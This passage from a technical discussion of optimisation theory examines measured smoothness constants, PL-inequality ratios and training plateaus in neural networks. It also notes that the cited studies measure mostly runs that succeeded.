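The descent lemma fits practice poorly too. Tran and colleagues estimated local smoothness constants of 10³ to 10⁶ in networks trained with tuned learning rates. They also took the inner product of each step with a fresh gradient at its end point. In almost every deep-learning experiment it was positive on average, so the steps tended to overshoot and end where the loss was rising again. Plain gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L cannot overshoot in this way. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a text collection, where the average became positive after they shuffled the data.

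Curvature also changes during training. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) trained language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on web text, using SGD with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. After a brief initial phase, their estimate of the local smoothness constant fell roughly in proportion to the loss. They computed it by comparing gradients from different mini-batches, so it includes some sampling noise.

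If curvature is highest at the start of training and falls with the loss, the first steps need to be small. Alimisis and colleagues prove that under a PL inequality, the worst-case number of steps with a fixed step size grows almost in proportion to the starting loss gap. Increasing the step size as the loss falls avoids much of this growth. A PL-based estimate of early progress must therefore use values of the PL ratio and L from the same stage of training.

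### What the runs show about escape

The LSTM experiments come closest to tracking the PL ratio through a plateau. During the initial plateau, a full gradient step sometimes moved the weights away from their eventual end point. The aiming condition failed there, as did the PL inequality with any useful constant, but the models went on to train normally. This agrees with the two-weight example, where a tiny PL ratio does not prevent escape. Explaining how the LSTMs escaped would require measurements of curvature on the plateau.

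The high ratios for image classifiers provide little evidence about escape, because the measurement window begins after the first 15 epochs, which Aich and colleagues describe as a period of oscillation, not a plateau. Leaving out the start can hide a plateau completely. For example, the lowest ratio on the whole path of the two-weight flow from (0.01, 0.01) is 0.0002. If we run the flow for 100 units of time and measure only from 8 to 80, a window with the same proportions, the lowest ratio is 2.0.

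For transformers, the measurements above cover curvature, gradient direction and the α-β condition, but not the PL ratio. None of these studies follows the ratio through a collapse of features or of a policy. Gopalani and Hu followed transformers through a plateau with nearly parallel internal vectors, but they tracked the vectors' similarity and the attention maps, not the PL ratio. Balboni and Bacciu measured the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the features of different inputs. This eigenvalue hardly changed with squared loss and rose slightly with cross-entropy, so their networks did not drift towards collapse.

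The choice of runs also limits what these studies can show. Balboni and Bacciu analysed only settings that reached more than 12% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tuned their settings for accuracy, and Tran and colleagues tuned their learning rates. Nearly all the measurements therefore come from runs that succeeded. To find out whether a low PL ratio predicts failure, researchers would also need to measure runs that got stuck.
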